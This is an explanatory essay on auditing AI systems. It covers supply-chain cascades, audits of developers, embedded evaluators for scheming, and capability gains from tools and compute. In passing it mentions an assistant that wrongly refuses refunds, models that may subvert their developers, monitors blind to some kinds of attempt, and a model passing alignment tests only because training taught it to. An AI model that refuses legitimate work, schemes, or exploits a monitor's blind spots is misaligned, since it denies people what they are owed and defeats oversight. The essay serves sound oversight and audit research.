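Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 12 of 300 refunds in the shop's test. The shop knows something is wrong, but not which part to fix.

Neumann and Singh analyse this problem as a cascade, in which the effects of successive components accumulate along a supply chain. They look at both what each part does (a component cascade) and who controls it (a stakeholder cascade). For example, a database adds information, an instruction changes how the model handles it, and a filter removes some of the result. Who controls a part usually determines who can see it.

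The shop may have told its model to accept photographs as proof of damage, while the AI company may have added a higher-priority instruction to be suspicious of uploaded images. The shop would see the refusals and its own instruction, but not the AI company's instruction that caused them. Auditors likewise lose track of data whenever it passes from one organisation's component to another's. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect, wouldn't solve this, because the software around it can still be closed.

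The shop can find some causes by experiment. It could replace the delivery agent with a script that always gives the right answer and rerun the 300 conversations. If the refusals stopped, the agent's replies must have contributed. But the shop can test only the parts it can replace this way, and it can't replace the AI company's hidden instruction.

Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how data changes at each point where components interact. They accept that full disclosure could help attackers, who could tailor their messages to a published safety instruction, so they suggest controlled disclosure. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show how a cause can get lost but not how often this happens.

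### Auditing the developer

An AI company can cause harm without selling anything. It might let thieves copy a dangerous model, or give an unreleased one too much freedom inside its own computer systems. Testing its products would reveal neither problem. Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, therefore argues that outsiders should pay more attention to the company as a whole. (Brundage also led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.)

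Security is the clearest example. Whether a company updates its software quickly, or lets employees open work accounts on their own phones, affects how easily someone could steal any of its models.

The company may also know things about its users that a product test can't show. Suppose a model receives many requests to find flaws in a free software library. They might come from the library's maintainers, who want to fix the flaws, or from a government agency that wants to exploit them. The model's answers could be identical in both cases. Someone at the company has to investigate the accounts to find out who is asking, and an auditor can check whether the company does this.

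Brundage also describes "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a company has strong reasons to deceive, testing the product it hands over won't prove that it uses the same one. Auditors would need other evidence, such as internal documents and interviews with staff.

Brundage's remaining argument is that auditors have limited time and can examine company policies more thoroughly than products, because policies change more slowly. When he wrote, no leading company had publicly updated its main safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more than four systems over the same period. This is a good reason to start with the company, but a company can faithfully follow a bad policy for years. Brundage accepts that auditors must examine some systems in detail to tell whether a company is following its policy.

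### A company's record of misbehaviour

METR has turned this idea into a programme. Its *November 2025 progress report* describes plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI separately for each company "as an entity", repeat the assessments periodically, and combine them into a public assessment of the whole industry.

METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* that periodic assessments of companies were much more promising for risks from misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release.

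The attack on Hugging Face supports this conclusion. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It is preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome. But most of the agents involved ran on a model OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a test triggered by a release would never have happened.

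An assessor with this access could compile a record of how a company's models behaved during training, in evaluations and in internal use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that such a record would have to support:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
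- The model never attempted it in internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

The third claim is unusually easy to disprove, since one logged attempt is enough. But a clean log supports the claim only to the extent that the monitors can detect attempts, so the third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors detect 80% of attempts and their misses are independent, three attempts would all escape notice less than 1% of the time. But if the monitors can't recognise some kind of attempt, the log would stay clean even after a hundred attempts of that kind.

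Companies already collect some of this evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Apollo's four claims give auditors something specific to check, which partly answers the first objection. The measurement problem remains, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a demanding test.

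Auditors also depend on what companies show them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's restraint.

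METR expected better terms in future, because leading companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or money, or if companies ignore their findings.

Inside access would also help people who study how components interact. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods from older safety industries to a coding agent inside an AI company. It doesn't attempt a definitive risk assessment, because that would require operational data that companies don't publish but an embedded evaluator could obtain.

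Even a thorough audit covers only what the developer does and sees. The AI company has thousands of customers who connect its model to other companies' tools. It receives the text the shop sends to the model, so it might notice an obvious fraud, but it doesn't know whether the kettle came back. If the shop had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the developer wouldn't see even the text. Auditing every integrator too would be impractical because there are far too many.

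### Gains that don't come from the base model

Outside integrators can also make a model more capable than its developer expected. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of improvement that don't come from a model's initial training or the standard training that follows it.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or combining many attempts. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a small model, match the larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A safety policy is therefore less reliable than it looks if it assumes that openly available models will stay well behind the best closed ones.

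Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

Big Sleep shows that the gains from building a system around a model can be large. It doesn't show that developers can't foresee those gains, because Google built both the system and the model inside it. The complex hacking system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025 is a better example of gains that developers can't foresee.

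Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training computation would have. They admit that what secret assets could add is very hard to estimate, because outsiders can't test them.

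These gains weaken any policy that relies on finding dangerous capabilities before release. A developer can try many tools and instructions, but not everything other people will invent over the following year. Inventing a better arrangement also costs little compared with training a model, and others can copy it freely.

Goemans and colleagues would first improve the checks on models. Testers would ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. If they assumed a criminal with $10,000 and a month, for example, they could decide how much computing power to use and which tools to try. After release, developers would watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques and repeat their tests when one appeared.

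Other proposals cover more than the model itself. Companies whose systems substantially extend a model's abilities would run their own safety tests. Cloud providers might look for both suspicious content and a sudden rise in computing use before inspecting a customer's records, if they could do so without violating privacy. Society would also prepare for some safeguards to fail, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

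Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on more of the responsibility. But they say developers must keep assessing their own models, including with standard tools attached. They also acknowledge that it would be hard to identify the few systems that matter among so many, and that nobody has studied in depth whether monitoring by cloud providers is feasible.

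The refund assistant would probably not be one of those few systems. Goemans and colleagues write that most products, including customer service agents, don't meaningfully extend what AI can do, and that extra safety duties for their makers may not be useful. But they are concerned with dangerous capabilities, and an assistant can refund the wrong customer without having any.

### Why check models at all?

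Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies do it, but anyone can build a product on one. A regulator with 50 specialists could get to know every leading developer well, but could hardly visit every business that uses a chatbot.

Release also gives developers a natural deadline for testing. Until then, no customer depends on the model, and the company can add safeguards, delay it or cancel it. That is too late for risks from internal use, but it is the last chance to act before thousands of integrators connect the model to their products.

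The strongest reason is that every downstream system inherits the model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The shop's assistant then has the same ability, and a customer who gets past the filters might be able to use it. Neither the shop nor its delivery firm would think to test a refund assistant for this. Every integrator can learn of the danger from one evaluation, and the AI company can try to remove the ability or block its use for all of them.

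A model-level check is much less reliable for ruling out a danger than for showing that one exists. Even if the same evaluation finds no such ability, someone may still produce it with better tools, more computing power or a second model, as the experiment with Claude 3 Opus and weaker models showed.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any system built on it can do. They concede that many of the best-known gains from building systems around models, including Big Sleep, relied on models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if the limit stays the same, cheaper techniques let more people reach it. This is a good argument for adding other checks, and they don't propose abandoning checks on models.

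### Four cases

The best combination depends on who controls the configuration and who can see inside it.

| Case | Rely mainly on | Add | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released open-weight model | Capability tests before release | An audit of the developer's tests and release decision; monitoring of new techniques | Someone finds a dangerous use after release |
| One company's product | Whole-system tests | An audit of the developer | Rare failures, and faults the auditors don't look for |
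| Product with parts from several suppliers | Whole-system tests and enforced limits | Component certificates; model checks upstream | A hidden change or a false assumption |
| Independent agents meeting online | Limits that hold whatever the other agent does | Tests with varied partners; identifiers and shared incident reports | Harm that arises only across many agents |

For a released open-weight model, most of the assurance has to come from testing the model before release. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Refusals therefore offer little protection, so testers should train them away and measure the dangerous capabilities that remain, using the tools and computing power that a determined user could afford. An auditor can check whether the company tested honestly and acted on the results. Developers can't rely on whole-system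 tests to decide whether to release the model, because most of the systems that will use it don't exist yet, but each integrator should still test its own system.

Whole-system tests work best when one company makes the model, the tools and the connecting software. The company knows when any part changes, so it can test each new configuration before customers use it. It can also trace a failure through its own logs, which removes much of the difficulty that Neumann and Singh describe. The main danger is that it tests too little, or tests a different version from the one it sells. Auditing the developer addresses both problems and covers the internal use that product tests miss. Contracts between components could still save some retesting, but the company doesn't need them to get information about its own components.

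The refund assistant needs a broader combination of methods. The shop should test the finished assistant, because no supplier can test the shop's connecting software. Enforced limits would cap the damage from mistakes that the tests miss. Component certificates would help the shop decide what to retest after an update and where to look when a test fails. The shop can't audit the AI company itself, so it has to rely on outside audits and evaluations for the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers explain the purpose and limits of their tests. A small shop could reasonably skip the certificates if it kept the refund limit low and had an employee approve anything unusual.

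Both approaches are hardest to apply to agents from different companies that meet online. Nobody assembles these agents, so nobody has a complete system to test, and auditing one developer reveals little about the others. Each company can still enforce rules that assume nothing about the other side's agent. For example, a retailer can pay a refund only after its depot has scanned the returned item.

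Such rules protect each company separately, but they don't prevent thousands of agents from causing harm together, for example by all selling the same shares at once. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If most agents run on the same few models, one subtle flaw could appear everywhere, and if they act in closely connected markets, one failure could set off others. Better tests with several agents would reveal some of these dangers, and identifiers would help investigators afterwards. But someone must also watch the whole market and be able to halt it, which neither the shop nor its suppliers can do.
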